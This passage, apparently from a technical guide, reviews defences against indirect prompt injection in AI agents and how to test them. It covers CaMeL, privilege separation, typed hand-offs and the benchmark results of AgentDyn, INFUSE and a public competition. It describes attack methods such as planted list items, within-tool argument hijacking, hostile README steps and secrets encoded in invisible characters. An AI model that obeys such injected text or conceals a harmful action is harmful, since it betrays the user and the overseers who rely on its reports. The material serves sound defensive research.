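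The four results between 22.2% and 28.7% differ by at most seven attacks, so their order is not reliable. CaMeL's normal version would probably have done better without a bug that meant it failed to track where some values came from. Choi and colleagues reported the bug to CaMeL's developers. The strict version stopped every attack, but its utility was 36.5%, compared with 86.5% with no defence. Utility was 83.3% with randomisation and 81.4% with Progent.

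Most of the data injections that got past randomisation added an item to a list. For example, if the user asks for the total of all payments, an attacker can insert a fake payment into the description of a real one. The fake has the wrong field names, but the model adds up everything that looks like a payment. Random endings on field names helped more when the model had to read a particular field, because the attacker could not reproduce its name. They can't protect plain prose or Markdown, which have no field names to change.

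A JSON parser would not count the fake payment, so the harness could parse the payments and compute the total in ordinary code, then give the model only the result. It could also pass on only emails from the supplier's authenticated address. The model would then not have to decide from the text which records are real, though a false amount in a real record would still be counted.

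## Limiting what data can do, according to the task

Changing the format of outside text does not guarantee that a model will read it correctly. Other defences assume that an attacker will sometimes mislead the model, and they restrict what the agent can then do. How much these restrictions reduce the agent's usefulness depends on its task. An assistant that totals invoices can work under tight restrictions, but one that has to follow a README becomes much less useful.

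Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) state the principle behind these defences in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*: once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects. They doubt that general-purpose agents built on current models can guarantee this, and recommend agents designed for particular applications. They describe six design patterns for securing agents.

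| Pattern | How it works | What outside data can still change | Tasks it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | None of the model's choices | Requests from a known menu |
| Plan-then-execute | The model lists its tool calls before any tool runs | The content passed to those calls | Tasks whose steps follow from the request |
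| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted value, and code or another model combines the values | The value for that one document | The same question about many documents |
| Dual LLM | One model plans and calls tools, while another, without tools, reads outside data and stores its answers in variables that the planner cannot read | The contents of the variables | Passing text along without deciding anything from it |
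| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and tool-less models | Values in the program, and which of its branches runs | Tasks whose branches are known in advance |
| Context minimisation | The harness deletes text that later steps do not need | The steps before the deletion | Requests that may themselves contain pasted attacks |

### Fixing the plan first

Suppose a user asks the assistant to email today's schedule to the site manager. Under plan-then-execute, the model commits to two calls before it reads any calendar data, one to the calendar and one to the mail tool with the manager's address filled in. A payload in a calendar entry can't add a third call or change the recipient, but it can change the email's content.

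The protection is weaker when the plan names only the tools. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a file assistant that commits to one command for finding files and one for moving them. An injection could still make it find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive. *ToolFence* (2026) calls this within-tool hijacking, where the attacker keeps an allowed tool but changes an important argument. A plan should therefore also set in advance any arguments that the user's request supplies.

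Restricting tool calls also leaves the final answer unprotected. In one test case in *CapLite* (2026), the only instruction injected into a travel review is to include a certain sentence in the agent's reply. The injection takes effect in the text the user reads, without the agent making any unauthorised change.

### CaMeL and the origin of each value

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) adds a check on the arguments of tool calls. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a later extension, describes how CaMeL combines the dual LLM pattern with tracking where data came from.

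1. A privileged model reads the user's request and writes a program, without seeing any outside data.
2. An interpreter runs the program and calls the tools. When the program needs a value from outside text, a quarantined model with no tools extracts it.
3. The interpreter stores each value with tags, called capabilities, that travel with it through the program.
4. Before each tool call, a policy written as ordinary Python code checks the tags and allows or blocks the call.

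For the pump delivery, the program might be:

```
email = mail.latest(from_address = SUPPLIER)
date  = quarantined_model("Find the delivery date", email)
schedule.write(row = "pumps", value = date)
```

An injected instruction to send out a contract has no effect here, because no line of the program sends anything. If the program instead searched the whole inbox, the quarantined model might return a date from a stranger's email. A policy could then block the write because the date's tag does not trace it to the supplier. Without such a policy, the false date would go into the schedule. Choi and colleagues found that CaMeL's normal policies still miss many data injections, and that the strict version, which stopped them all, sharply reduced utility.

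Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found a similar loss of utility on AgentDojo's banking tasks, where switching on CaMeL's policy checks halved its utility. Their system, which always keeps its checks on, matched the utility of CaMeL without checks, within the margin of error, and resisted attack in all but two of 1,296 runs. The loss may therefore come partly from CaMeL's implementation, though banking is only one of AgentDojo's four environments.

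CaMeL's tracking also has gaps. It marks a variable as secret when secret data causes the program to change it, but not when secret data causes the program to leave it unchanged. The unchanged variable can then reveal the secret while still counting as public. The loop that retries failed programs can also leak secrets, because whether a policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, and repeated attempts can reveal more.

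CaMeL also depends on the format of tool results. The privileged model has to write code that parses a result it has not seen, whereas an ordinary agent can work out the structure once the result arrives. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that AgentDojo's default tool descriptions don't specify what the tools return, and that CaMeL needed this information added to reach reasonable utility. The code works well with a JSON record whose fields are documented, but it must leave a README for the quarantined model to interpret, because a README has no fixed structure.

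Small models may be unable to do the task even when nothing is attacking them. On one Slack task without an attack, *CapLite* reports that CaMeL made 30 model calls with Qwen3-1.7B and never ran a tool. Granite-4.2-8B returned no code.

### One agent reads and another acts

A simpler way to limit the damage is to give the dangerous tools to an agent that never sees the original text. Cheng and Tsao (2026), in *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw*, tested this on an email assistant that summarised messages or answered questions about them. The attacker wanted it to send an unauthorised email. One agent read the messages and could only store a summary. A second agent could send email but read only the summary.

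The researchers ran 22,899 distinct attacks from an earlier public challenge against a single GPT-5-mini agent. They then tried the 649 that succeeded on three other configurations.

| Configuration | Successful attacks | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, no added defence | 649 | 100% |
| One agent, JSON summary | 92 | 14.18% |
| Two agents, no JSON format | 2 | 0.31% |
| Two agents, JSON summary | 0 | 0% |

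Separating the tools accounted for nearly all of the reduction in successful attacks. The difference between two successes and none could be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't show that JSON improves the two-agent design. The 14.18% may also overstate how much JSON helps on its own, because the researchers chose attacks that had succeeded once. Since a model's answers vary, some of those attacks would probably have failed on a second try even with no defence.

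The JSON summary had fields for the sender, the subject, a summary of the body and a list of action items. The last two held free text, and a list of action items is a natural place for instructions. Traces of the injection appeared in 63.7% of the summaries in the full design. A filter looked for email addresses, tool-call syntax and stock phrases, but it recorded matches without blocking them.

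The test was easier than real work in two ways. The acting agent had no legitimate reason to send emails, whereas an assistant that answers suppliers sends them all day. Cheng and Tsao also did not try attacks written to survive the summary, though an attacker who knew the design could write a request that reads like an ordinary action item.

### Handing over only numbers and choices

In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) stopped the quarantined agent from passing free text to the acting agent. It may pass only whole numbers, decimal numbers, yes-or-no values and choices from a list the developer wrote in advance. The researchers built three agents this way.

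| Agent | What the reading agent hands over | Utility, undefended → defended | ASR, undefended → defended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | Two scores from 0 to 10 for each product review | 21.8% → 22.4% | 31.7% → 0% |
| Calendar | Proposed meeting times from a fixed set of slots | 90.0% → 91.0% | 63.0% → 0% |
| Bug fixing | The type of bug, with file and line numbers | 68.3% → 45.0% | 98.9% → 0% |

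Meeting times can be reduced to a list of slots without losing anything the calendar agent needs, but reducing a bug report to file and line numbers loses the explanation, which holds much of the report's value. The researchers tried to recover some of that value by having another agent write three repair plans using only the hand-off and the code. A judge that could read the report then returned the number of the best plan. Even with this help, the agent fixed about a third fewer bugs.

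The protection covers only text that goes through the hand-off. The shopping agent still read the rest of each product page directly, including the description. On a real marketplace the seller writes the description, so it would need the same treatment as the reviews.

A field with *N* possible values can carry at most log₂ *N* bits of information, which is very little for most of these types:

```
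Yes or no                                     1 bit
Choice from 8 options                         3 bits
Date within the next 365 days                 about 8.5 bits
60 characters, lower-case letters and spaces  about 285 bits
```

The developer also decides in advance what each value means. A delivery date can move an entry in the schedule, but no date can stand for the instruction "send the contract to this address". The guarantee weakens if values have no size limit. A long list of numbers could spell out a sentence one letter at a time, so Jacob and colleagues limit the length of lists. A maximum size for whole numbers would be sensible for the same reason.

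A value that carries no instruction can still be false, and one false bit is enough to cause harm if an important action depends on it. For example, a user might say "If the pumps will arrive after 1 June, cancel the order". An attacker who gets the agent to accept a false date can then have the order cancelled. Jacob and colleagues exclude misleading data from their definition of prompt injection and say that their method does not protect against such data. Their 0% results therefore apply only to planted instructions.

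### When the task depends on outside instructions

These designs work best when the user's request determines the plan, so context-dependent tasks are harder for them. Wang and colleagues judged that 34 of the 41 defences they reviewed cannot support such tasks. On their benchmark, AgentPI, they tested four defences that work on the prompt and four that control the agent's actions.

Some defences stopped tool switching and delegation abuse but did little against the other three attack types. They included Progent, which restricts tool calls by policy, and MELON, which checks whether calls fit the user's task. With Progent, utility also fell below 30%. The prompt defences kept utility close to the undefended level but gave little protection.

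The checks can slow an agent down. Task Shield, which compares each action with the user's goals, took 3.1 times as long as the undefended agent, and MELON took 1.9 times as long. Progent was faster than the undefended agent, but Wang and colleagues attribute this to it refusing tasks early. They did not test CaMeL.

Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, did. Their benchmark has 60 tasks in shopping, GitHub and everyday errands, and 560 attack cases. Every task includes at least one helpful outside instruction, such as a checkout page telling the agent to log in first. The tasks take 7.1 steps on average, twice as many as in AgentDojo, where the researchers found that only 6 of 97 tasks require the agent to revise its plan. These are the results for GPT-4o, except for the last two rows:

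| Defence | Utility without attack | Utility under attack | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| Spotlighting | 55.0% | 52.2% | 27.6% |
| PIGuard | 10.0% | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| Tool Filter | 8.3% | 4.9% | 4.2% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 5.8% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 27.1% | 0.8% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| None (Llama 3.3 70B) | 10.0% | 6.2% | 11.9% |
| Meta-SecAlign 70B | 55.0% | 53.4% | 9.0% |

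CaMeL scored zero on all three measures with each of the four models tested. Li and colleagues say that a program written in advance can't handle steps that appear only during the task. The zero ASR is not evidence of security, because an agent that can't complete any tasks would also fail to carry out an attacker's instructions.

Tool Filter chooses the tools a task needs at the start and disables the rest. It fails if, for instance, a shop emails a one-time code at checkout and the agent's mail tool is disabled. Progent updates its permissions during the task, but with many tools its mistakes accumulate until it blocks almost everything useful. DRIFT makes a plan and checks whether departures from it are acceptable, which preserved more utility than CaMeL's fixed program.

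Li and colleagues consider Meta-SecAlign, the specially trained model, the most practical of these defences. It completed far more tasks than the Llama model it is based on and had a slightly lower ASR. But they tested it with only one stock attack, which they describe as weak against the latest models, so an attacker who adapts would probably succeed more than 9.0% of the time.

### How far the results count against plan-first designs

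There seems to be no published reply from CaMeL's developers to AgentDyn. The work on related designs does offer some answers.

Missing tool documentation or unsuitable policies could give CaMeL a score of zero even on tasks that a fixed program can handle. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* treats documenting what each tool returns as a modest, one-time job and a required part of the method, not an inherent limit on utility. *AutoDojo* (2026) left CaMeL out of its AgentDyn tests because CaMeL needs extensive policies written for each environment.

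*AutoDojo* also sorts AgentDyn's 60 tasks differently, counting only 12 as leaving the choice of action open, 30 as leaving a parameter open, and 18 as fully specified. This doesn't mean CaMeL should have completed the other 48, because a shop can require an unexpected login even when the user has fully specified the purchase. If the login is common enough to foresee, however, a developer could include it in the plan as an optional branch.

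Beurer-Kellner and colleagues argue that the choice and order of an email assistant's actions should very rarely depend on untrusted data, so a sufficiently flexible plan barely reduces the assistant's usefulness. *Learning to Inject* (2026), a paper on automated attacks, argues instead that fixed plans sacrifice the flexibility that makes agents useful. Which view is right depends on how often real tasks need an unplanned action. AgentDojo has few such tasks and AgentDyn consists of them by design, so neither benchmark shows how common they are in an office.

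AgentDyn also told its agents to finish without asking the user for confirmation, because agents that stopped to ask scored much lower. This is reasonable for measuring full automation, but it prevents agents from handling surprises by simply asking the user. *Learning to Inject* found that Claude Haiku 4.5 consistently asked for clarification before acting, and suggests that training models to do this for sensitive operations may be an effective defence.

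### Totalling the invoices

Suppose the user asks the office assistant to add up this month's invoices. The steps are the same whatever the files contain, so map-reduce fits well. A separate model reads each file and returns whether it is an invoice and for what amount, and ordinary code adds the amounts:

```
File 1   invoice: yes   amount: 1200.00
File 2   invoice: yes   amount:  860.00
File 3   invoice: yes   amount:  500.00   (planted by a stranger)
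Total                           2560.00
```

If the third file also contains an instruction to count the other invoices twice, the instruction has no effect, because the model that reads it has no access to the other files or to the addition. The stranger can still add 500, or 500,000, to the total. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend combining values with a method that tolerates tampering with individual inputs, but a sum is not such a method. Jacob and colleagues could use the median score of their product reviews, but the user here needs the exact total. The harness should therefore accept only invoices that match a known supplier and a purchase order in the company's own records.

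Allowing a model to return only an amount sacrifices some utility when one file explains another. For example, a credit note might say that it replaces an earlier invoice, and the model would leave this out. The developer can add a field for the replaced invoice's number, but anything that doesn't fit the fields has to go to a person.

### Answering a supplier's email

The user now asks the assistant to answer an email from Hartmann Pumps asking which gate the delivery truck should use. A fixed plan can read the email, look up the information and reply to the supplier's verified address. This stops a payload from redirecting the reply, but not from changing what it contains. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a hidden instruction that makes the assistant search for sensitive information and encode it in the reply using characters the user can't see.

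The dual LLM pattern has the same weakness if the quarantined model writes the reply. That model has no tools, but it can include anything it has read, so the harness should give it only the incoming email and information the supplier is allowed to know. A CaMeL policy could block a reply containing data from the contracts folder.

A typed hand-off gives stronger protection for routine questions. The quarantined model chooses from "delivery gate", "opening hours", "order number" and "other", and the harness inserts the matching answer into a template, so the sender can get only answers the company has already approved. The assistant can no longer handle unusual questions, which all fall under "other" and go to the user.

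For those, the user can check a draft before it goes out. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider this a small burden on a desktop and a larger one through a voice interface. This check catches a wrong recipient or an obviously strange request, but even a careful reader can miss hidden characters, so the harness should remove them before showing the draft and then send exactly the text the user approved.

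### Following the README's setup steps

The third request, "Do what the README's setup section says", is the hardest because the plan is in the outside data. An action selector has no suitable actions to choose from unless the developer defines them, and a program written before the model reads the file can't contain the steps. If the privileged model reads the README to write its plan, it loses the isolation that protected it.

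The developer can allow a small set of setup actions and have a quarantined model translate each step into one of them:

```
install(package from the approved list)
copy_template(name from the project's list)
set_port(number from 1024 to 65535)
run_tests()
```

If a stranger has added a fifth step that sends the contact list to an outside address, no action matches it, so the harness stops and asks the user. It also stops at legitimate steps that nobody anticipated, such as a custom script. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues propose a similar restriction for coding agents, which would see outside documentation only as a strictly formatted description of the documented functions, for example with names of at most 30 characters. The agent would lose the explanations and examples. Their paper doesn't measure how much worse the agent would perform without them, but the drop from 68.3% to 45.0% in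 the bug-fixing test suggests that the difference could be considerable.

If the steps are too varied to list, the assistant can run them in a sandbox, an isolated environment that contains no contact list or passwords and can reach only approved servers. The assistant can then follow more of the README, but any step that needs a blocked server or a real password will fail. The user could also read the setup section and approve that exact version, and the harness would refuse to continue if the file changed. This takes the user time and catches only the problems they notice.

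In all three cases, an attacker can still tamper with an approved package or plant a step that looks like normal setup work. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that a hijacked coding agent can reference a malicious package in the code without installing it, and the user may install it later when the program fails to run. Someone therefore needs to check the finished project before it is run outside the sandbox on a machine that holds real data.

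## Testing an agent across formats, tasks and domains

The defences in the last two sections did well in some tests and badly in others, so a published result is only a rough guide to how well a defence will work on a particular agent. Anyone who runs an agent has to test it with its own harness, data formats and tasks.

### The procedure

1. Choose tasks from the real deployment. Take them from logs of what users have asked for, in roughly the same proportions, and include requests that let outside text decide something.
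2. List the surfaces. Save the agent context from ordinary runs and mark every passage that an outsider could have written.
3. Vary one factor at a time. Keep the model, harness, system prompt and spending limits fixed while changing the format, the position or the payload.
4. Confirm that the agent read the payload. Search the saved context for it after any conversion, and record the conditional ASR beside the plain one.
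5. Score the attack and the user's task separately.
6. Repeat the test with adaptive attacks, including on the combinations that looked safe.

For the fifth step, Mou and colleagues break each task into conditions that code can check in the final state of the environment. For the office assistant, the conditions might be that the row for the pumps has the right date and that no other row has changed. These checks give the same result every time, but they miss an attack that affects only what the agent tells the user.

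The results for GPT-4.1 show why a test needs to measure both ASR and utility. A payload written as an invented conversation had an ASR of 58.0%, and the agent met 41.3% of the conditions for the user's task. A payload that specified a tool and its arguments had a higher ASR, 75.6%, but the agent still met 74.1% of the conditions. A tester who measured only utility would have noticed only the weaker attack.

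### A plan with 720 runs

The office assistant could receive emails in four formats (free text, JSON, YAML and HTML), with the payload at the start, in the middle or at the end of the body. The payload could be an instruction or a false value that the task depends on. With 30 tasks, that makes:

```
4 formats × 3 positions × 2 payload kinds × 30 tasks = 720 runs
```

Running each task once in each format without a payload adds 120 runs and provides a baseline for utility. Adding three more surfaces would raise the number of runs with a payload from 720 to 2,880, so it makes sense to try a few tasks on every surface first and run the full plan only on the surfaces that matter.

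The plan has 24 combinations of format, position and payload, with 30 runs each. If no attack succeeds in one of them, the true success rate could still be close to 10%. With a true rate *p*, the chance of 30 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^30, and this drops to 5% only when *p* reaches 9.5%:

```
(1 - p)^30 = 0.05   →   p = 1 - 0.05^(1/30) = 0.095
```

A quick approximation is to divide 3 by the number of runs. If the agent read the payload in only 20 of the 30 runs, the limit for the conditional ASR is about 14%. Pooling the combinations gives lower limits:

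| Results pooled over | Runs | Highest plausible rate after zero successes |
|---|---|---|
| One combination | 30 | 9.5% |
| One format | 180 | 1.7% |
| One position | 240 | 1.2% |
| One payload kind | 360 | 0.8% |

The lower rows are too optimistic because they treat all runs as independent. The 180 runs for JSON use the same 30 tasks six times each, and an assistant that ignores a payload during one task will probably ignore a similar payload during the same task. Statisticians correct for this with the correlation *ρ* between runs of the same task:

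```
effective runs = 180 / (1 + (6 - 1) × ρ)
```

If *ρ* is 0.5, the 180 runs are equivalent to about 51 independent ones, and the limit rises from 1.7% to nearly 6%. Adding tasks therefore improves the estimate of the overall rate more than repeating the same ones.

Reusing tasks does help when comparing formats, because each JSON run has a free-text run with the same task, position and payload. Suppose that among 180 such pairs, the attack succeeds in both formats in 6, only in free text in 20, only in JSON in 4, and in neither in 150. The ASR is 14.4% for free text and 5.6% for JSON. Only the 24 pairs with different outcomes provide evidence of a difference between formats, and a 20–4 split would be very unlikely if format made no difference. The evidence would be weaker if most of the 20 free-text-only successes came from two or three tasks.

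### INFUSE as a worked case

The terminal-agent benchmark INFUSE, by Nguyen and colleagues, follows much of this procedure on a large scale. Its 40 tasks range from fixing bugs to organising files. Of its 56 attacks, 11 steal data, 13 tamper with data, 12 raise access rights, 10 damage systems or disable safeguards, and 10 bring in untrusted software. The researchers tested 19 models in Mini-SWE-Agent, a simple harness in which the model issues one shell command per turn inside an isolated container. They also tested every model on the tasks without an attack, except Claude 3 Haiku, which its developer had retired.

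Each model could be tested on up to 2,240 combinations of task and attack, but coverage varied widely. Gemma 3 12B had 1,977 attacked runs and Gemini 3 Flash Preview had 94. The published average of 19.6% weights every model equally, even though the 20.2% for Gemini 3 Flash Preview has a 95% confidence interval of about 13% to 29%.

INFUSE is less useful for studying payload position or repeated attempts, because 50 of its 56 attacks add the payload at the end of the surface and each combination ran only once.

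The researchers scored every attacked run in two ways. GPT-4o-mini, acting as a judge, read the record of the run and decided whether the payload had influenced the agent's actions or decisions. Program code also looked for concrete traces, such as a request to the attacker's server or a changed password file. The average ASR was 19.6% according to the judge and 15.4% according to the code, but the two could differ much more for a single model:

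| Model | ASR, judge | ASR, code | Utility without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 16.8% | 7.5% | 17.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.6% | 19.6% | 92.5% |
| GPT-5 | 26.3% | 25.8% | 92.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.4% | 8.6% | 75.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.2% | 11.4% | 62.5% |

The judge counted fewer compromises for GPT-5.4 than for GPT-3.5 Turbo, but the code counted many more. Nguyen and colleagues examined 50 disagreements between the two methods. When only the judge reported a compromise, the agent had usually started to follow the payload without finishing. When only the code reported one, the agent had usually done something harmless that matched the code's pattern, such as writing a file it needed anyway. A weak model that starts following many payloads but finishes few will therefore score worse with the judge than with the code.

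Three people then labelled 219 runs without seeing the judge's verdicts. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The published rates imply that the judge and the human reviewers agreed on about 82% of the runs. Since both labelled most runs as not compromised, they would have agreed on about 62% by chance:

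```
kappa = (0.82 - 0.62) / (1 - 0.62) = 0.53
```

The human reviewers had a kappa of 0.85 with each other. A majority vote of three judges from different model families had a kappa of 0.92 with the human consensus, so the committee seems well worth the extra cost. The single judge would probably do better on ordinary runs, because the researchers chose 100 of the 219 runs from those on which the three judges had disagreed. But when it judged 388 runs a second time, it gave the same verdict only 90.2% of the time.

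### When a low rate means the agent stopped early

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest ASR in INFUSE, at 3.2%, but a spending limit cut its runs short. Each task had a limit of 20 to 60 steps and a budget of $1 to $3, which covers fewer steps with an expensive model.

The table contains two warning signs. With no attack present, Sonnet 4.6 completed fewer tasks than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, as expected if it was running out of budget. The code found traces of an attack in 11.4% of Sonnet's runs, over three times the judge's rate, though some of these may be harmless matches.

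A tester can catch this problem by recording why each run ended. Suppose 60 of 100 runs hit the budget before the agent reads the payload, and the agent obeys it in 3 of the other 40. The ASR is 3% and the conditional ASR is 7.5%. Rerunning the 60 with a larger budget is better than dropping them, because they are probably the longer tasks, which may have a different rate.

### Moving the attacks to another harness

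Nguyen and colleagues took attacks that had succeeded in Mini-SWE-Agent and repeated them in Claude Code and Codex, keeping the model, task and attack the same. Only 102 of 456 attacks (22.4%) succeeded again.

| Harness | Model | Attacks repeated | Succeeded again (95% interval) | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 28.0% (14–48%) | 56.0% |
| Claude Code | GPT-4o-mini | 122 | 18.9% (13–27%) | 20.5% |
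| Claude Code | Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 98 | 35.7% (27–46%) | 62.2% |
| Codex CLI | GPT-4o-mini | 118 | 21.2% (15–29%) | 13.6% |
| Codex CLI | GPT-5-Nano | 43 | 9.3% (4–22%) | 46.5% |
| Codex CLI | GPT-5.4 | 50 | 16.0% (8–29%) | 56.0% |

The experiment doesn't establish why so many failed. Both systems give the model structured tools instead of a bare command line, and both have their own system prompts. Either difference could change which files the agent opens and how a payload looks when it arrives. The researchers found that the route they used to reach the model changed the ASR by only 2.5 percentage points.

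Some of the drop probably isn't due to the new harness. As in Cheng and Tsao's test, the attacks had all worked once before, so some would probably have failed on a second try in the old harness too. The judge may also have wrongly counted some of the original attacks as successes. And GPT-4o-mini, which accounts for more than half of the repeated attacks, completed only 14–21% of the user's tasks in the new harnesses, compared with 62.6% in the main test's attacked runs. It may have been less able to carry out the attacker's tasks as well.

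Repeating the same 456 attacks in Mini-SWE-Agent would distinguish between these explanations. If 70% succeeded there again, the harness would explain the drop from 70% to 22%.

Nobody reran the attacks that had failed in the old harness, and some of them might succeed in Claude Code, so the 22.4% is also not the ASR of the new harnesses. A company that moves its agent to another harness should therefore test it again from the start.

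### A public competition

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week competition, with $40,000 in prizes, in which people wrote their own attacks, whereas INFUSE uses attacks fixed in advance. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. Of the 41 scenarios, 18 used ordinary tools, 15 involved coding, and 8 required the agent to operate a screen with mouse and keyboard. The final results leave out the four scenarios from an opening round.

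An attack usually counted as successful only if the agent took a specified harmful action and its final answer did not reveal that anything was wrong. Code checked most of the actions, and an LLM judge scored the answers. Attacks succeeded most often in tool use (4.8% of attempts), followed by computer use (3.1%) and coding (2.5%). The published 95% intervals extend less than 0.2 percentage points on either side of these rates.

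These intervals are too narrow because they treat each attempt as independent, but a few skilled participants made a large share of the attempts and reused what worked. Unlike the other scenarios, the coding ones were built from real transcripts. The researchers suggest that this makes them more similar to the models' safety training, which could explain the lower rate.

The settings don't rank in the same order for every model. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an ASR of 16.2% in computer use and 8.9% in tool use, and Claude Opus 4.5 had 1.1% and 0.6%. Across all settings, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest ASR (8.5%) and Claude Opus 4.5 the lowest (0.5%).

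These rates may overstate or understate the risk in real use. Participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, while most real attackers would not. But the requirement to hide the attack lowers the rates considerably. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and hid it in roughly half of those.

### One attempt and many attempts

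An ASR of 0.5% per attempt sounds safe, but participants still broke Claude Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios (35%). Both figures are correct. One is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and the other is the share of scenarios in which a persistent attacker eventually gets through. If attempts were independent, it would be easy to convert the single-attempt rate *p* into the rate after *k* attempts:

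```
rate after k attempts = 1 - (1 - p)^k
```

Participants made about 12,000 attempts against Opus 4.5, or roughly 325 per scenario. With a *p* of 0.5%, the formula predicts at least one success in about 80% of scenarios, more than twice the observed share. The successes must have been concentrated in the easier scenarios, though participants also spread their attempts unevenly.

Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.6, as reported by VentureBeat, show the same pattern. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking and no added safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the rate would have reached 78.6% after about eight attempts and nearly 100% after 200. Both reported rates could be explained by a mixture in which about 21% of the scenarios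 could not be broken and each attempt on the rest had a 23% chance of success. That would give a rate of about 18% after one attempt and 79% after 200.

Attempts on the same scenario share its difficulty and often most of their wording. An attacker who learns from failures can also make later attempts more likely to succeed. The success rate for a single attempt and the rate over repeated attempts therefore can't be calculated from each other, so a test has to measure both.

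Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all 13 models, and many failed even on the model where they had first worked. Attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 transferred best, succeeding 44–81% of the time on the other models. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5.

### What developers report

Anthropic publishes the most detailed results broken down by surface. The figures below come from Anthropic's account of its browser defences, the VentureBeat report on Opus 4.6, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

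| Model | Test | Attempts | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Browser, no safeguards | 100 per environment | 8.0% of attacks the model encountered |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Browser, newest safeguards | 100 per environment | 1.4% of attacks the model encountered |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding, no safeguards | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | 200 | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
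| Claude Opus 4.8 | General test by the security company Gray Swan | 15 | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | General test by Gray Swan | 15 | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser, 129 scenarios | Not given in the news report | 0% |

Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in one setting, but attacks succeeded in most scenarios in another, which is the clearest reason to report results for each setting separately. Anthropic's system card for Opus 5, which describes the model's safety tests, reports that resistance to injection improved in coding, computer use and browser use.

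The browser rows may not all measure the same thing, so the drop from 8.0% to 0% may not show steady progress. The Opus 4.5 figures are shares of individual attacks, so 1.4% of a few thousand attacks could mean dozens of successes in one environment or one success in each of dozens of environments. For Opus 5, zero successes in 129 scenarios would still be compatible with a true rate of about 2.3%, even if the scenarios were a random sample of real web use. The zero also doesn't carry over to other setups. Edelman and colleagues measured 29.7% for Opus 5 in an office workspace, in a test that favoured the attacker.

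Other developers have published less than Anthropic, according to a comparison by VentureBeat. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.8 covered four surfaces and gave results for repeated attempts. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 had one score for known attacks on connectors, the links to outside services. Google had published no injection results for Gemini 3, and Meta reported only AgentDojo results for its Llama models. These gaps make it hard to compare vendors, especially on the surface a particular company uses.

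### Counting attacks and counting techniques

Developers also use successful attacks as training data. In an experiment from *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a larger collection of attacks produced a weaker defence than a smaller one, as Help Net Security reported in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*.

The researchers ran two automated attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith, against Qwen3-4B on 560 combinations of user task and attacker goal from AgentDyn. PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of them and collected 7,132 successful payloads, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and collected 4,282. The researchers then trained one copy of the model on each collection and tested both copies on 40 combinations from AgentDojo, using three attacks absent from the training. The worst-case attack success rate (ASR), meaning the highest of the three rates, was 47.5% for the copy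 trained on PISmith's payloads and 27.5% for the copy trained on RL-Hammer's.

The researchers repeated this with a second model and a second training method. Reinforcement learning (RL) rewards the model for completing the user's task without obeying the payload, and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches it to copy correct actions. The last column shows results for a third attacker, which the researchers built themselves. The number in brackets is how many of the 40 combinations were broken.

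| Model and training | RL-Hammer's payloads | PISmith's payloads | PIPETTE's payloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, RL | 27.5% (11) | 47.5% (19) | 20.0% (8) |
| Qwen3-4B, SFT | 15.0% (6) | 12.5% (5) | 2.5% (1) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, RL | 25.0% (10) | 27.5% (11) | 10.0% (4) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SFT | 15.0% (6) | 20.0% (8) | 5.0% (2) |

PISmith's collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four rows, but in two of these the difference is only one or two combinations. Even the difference between 19 and 11 could be chance, since the 95% intervals overlap (about 33–63% and 16–43%). On Llama, the two collections were almost the same size (1,783 and 1,671 payloads), so those rows provide little evidence about the effect of size. The 40 combinations are not typical, because the researchers chose ones where simple attacks had already succeeded against the untrained Qwen3-4B.

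The experiment is weak evidence that a larger collection does harm, because PIPETTE's collection was the largest on both models and gave the strongest defence in every row. The results suggest that the number of successful attacks poorly predicts how much an agent learns from them.

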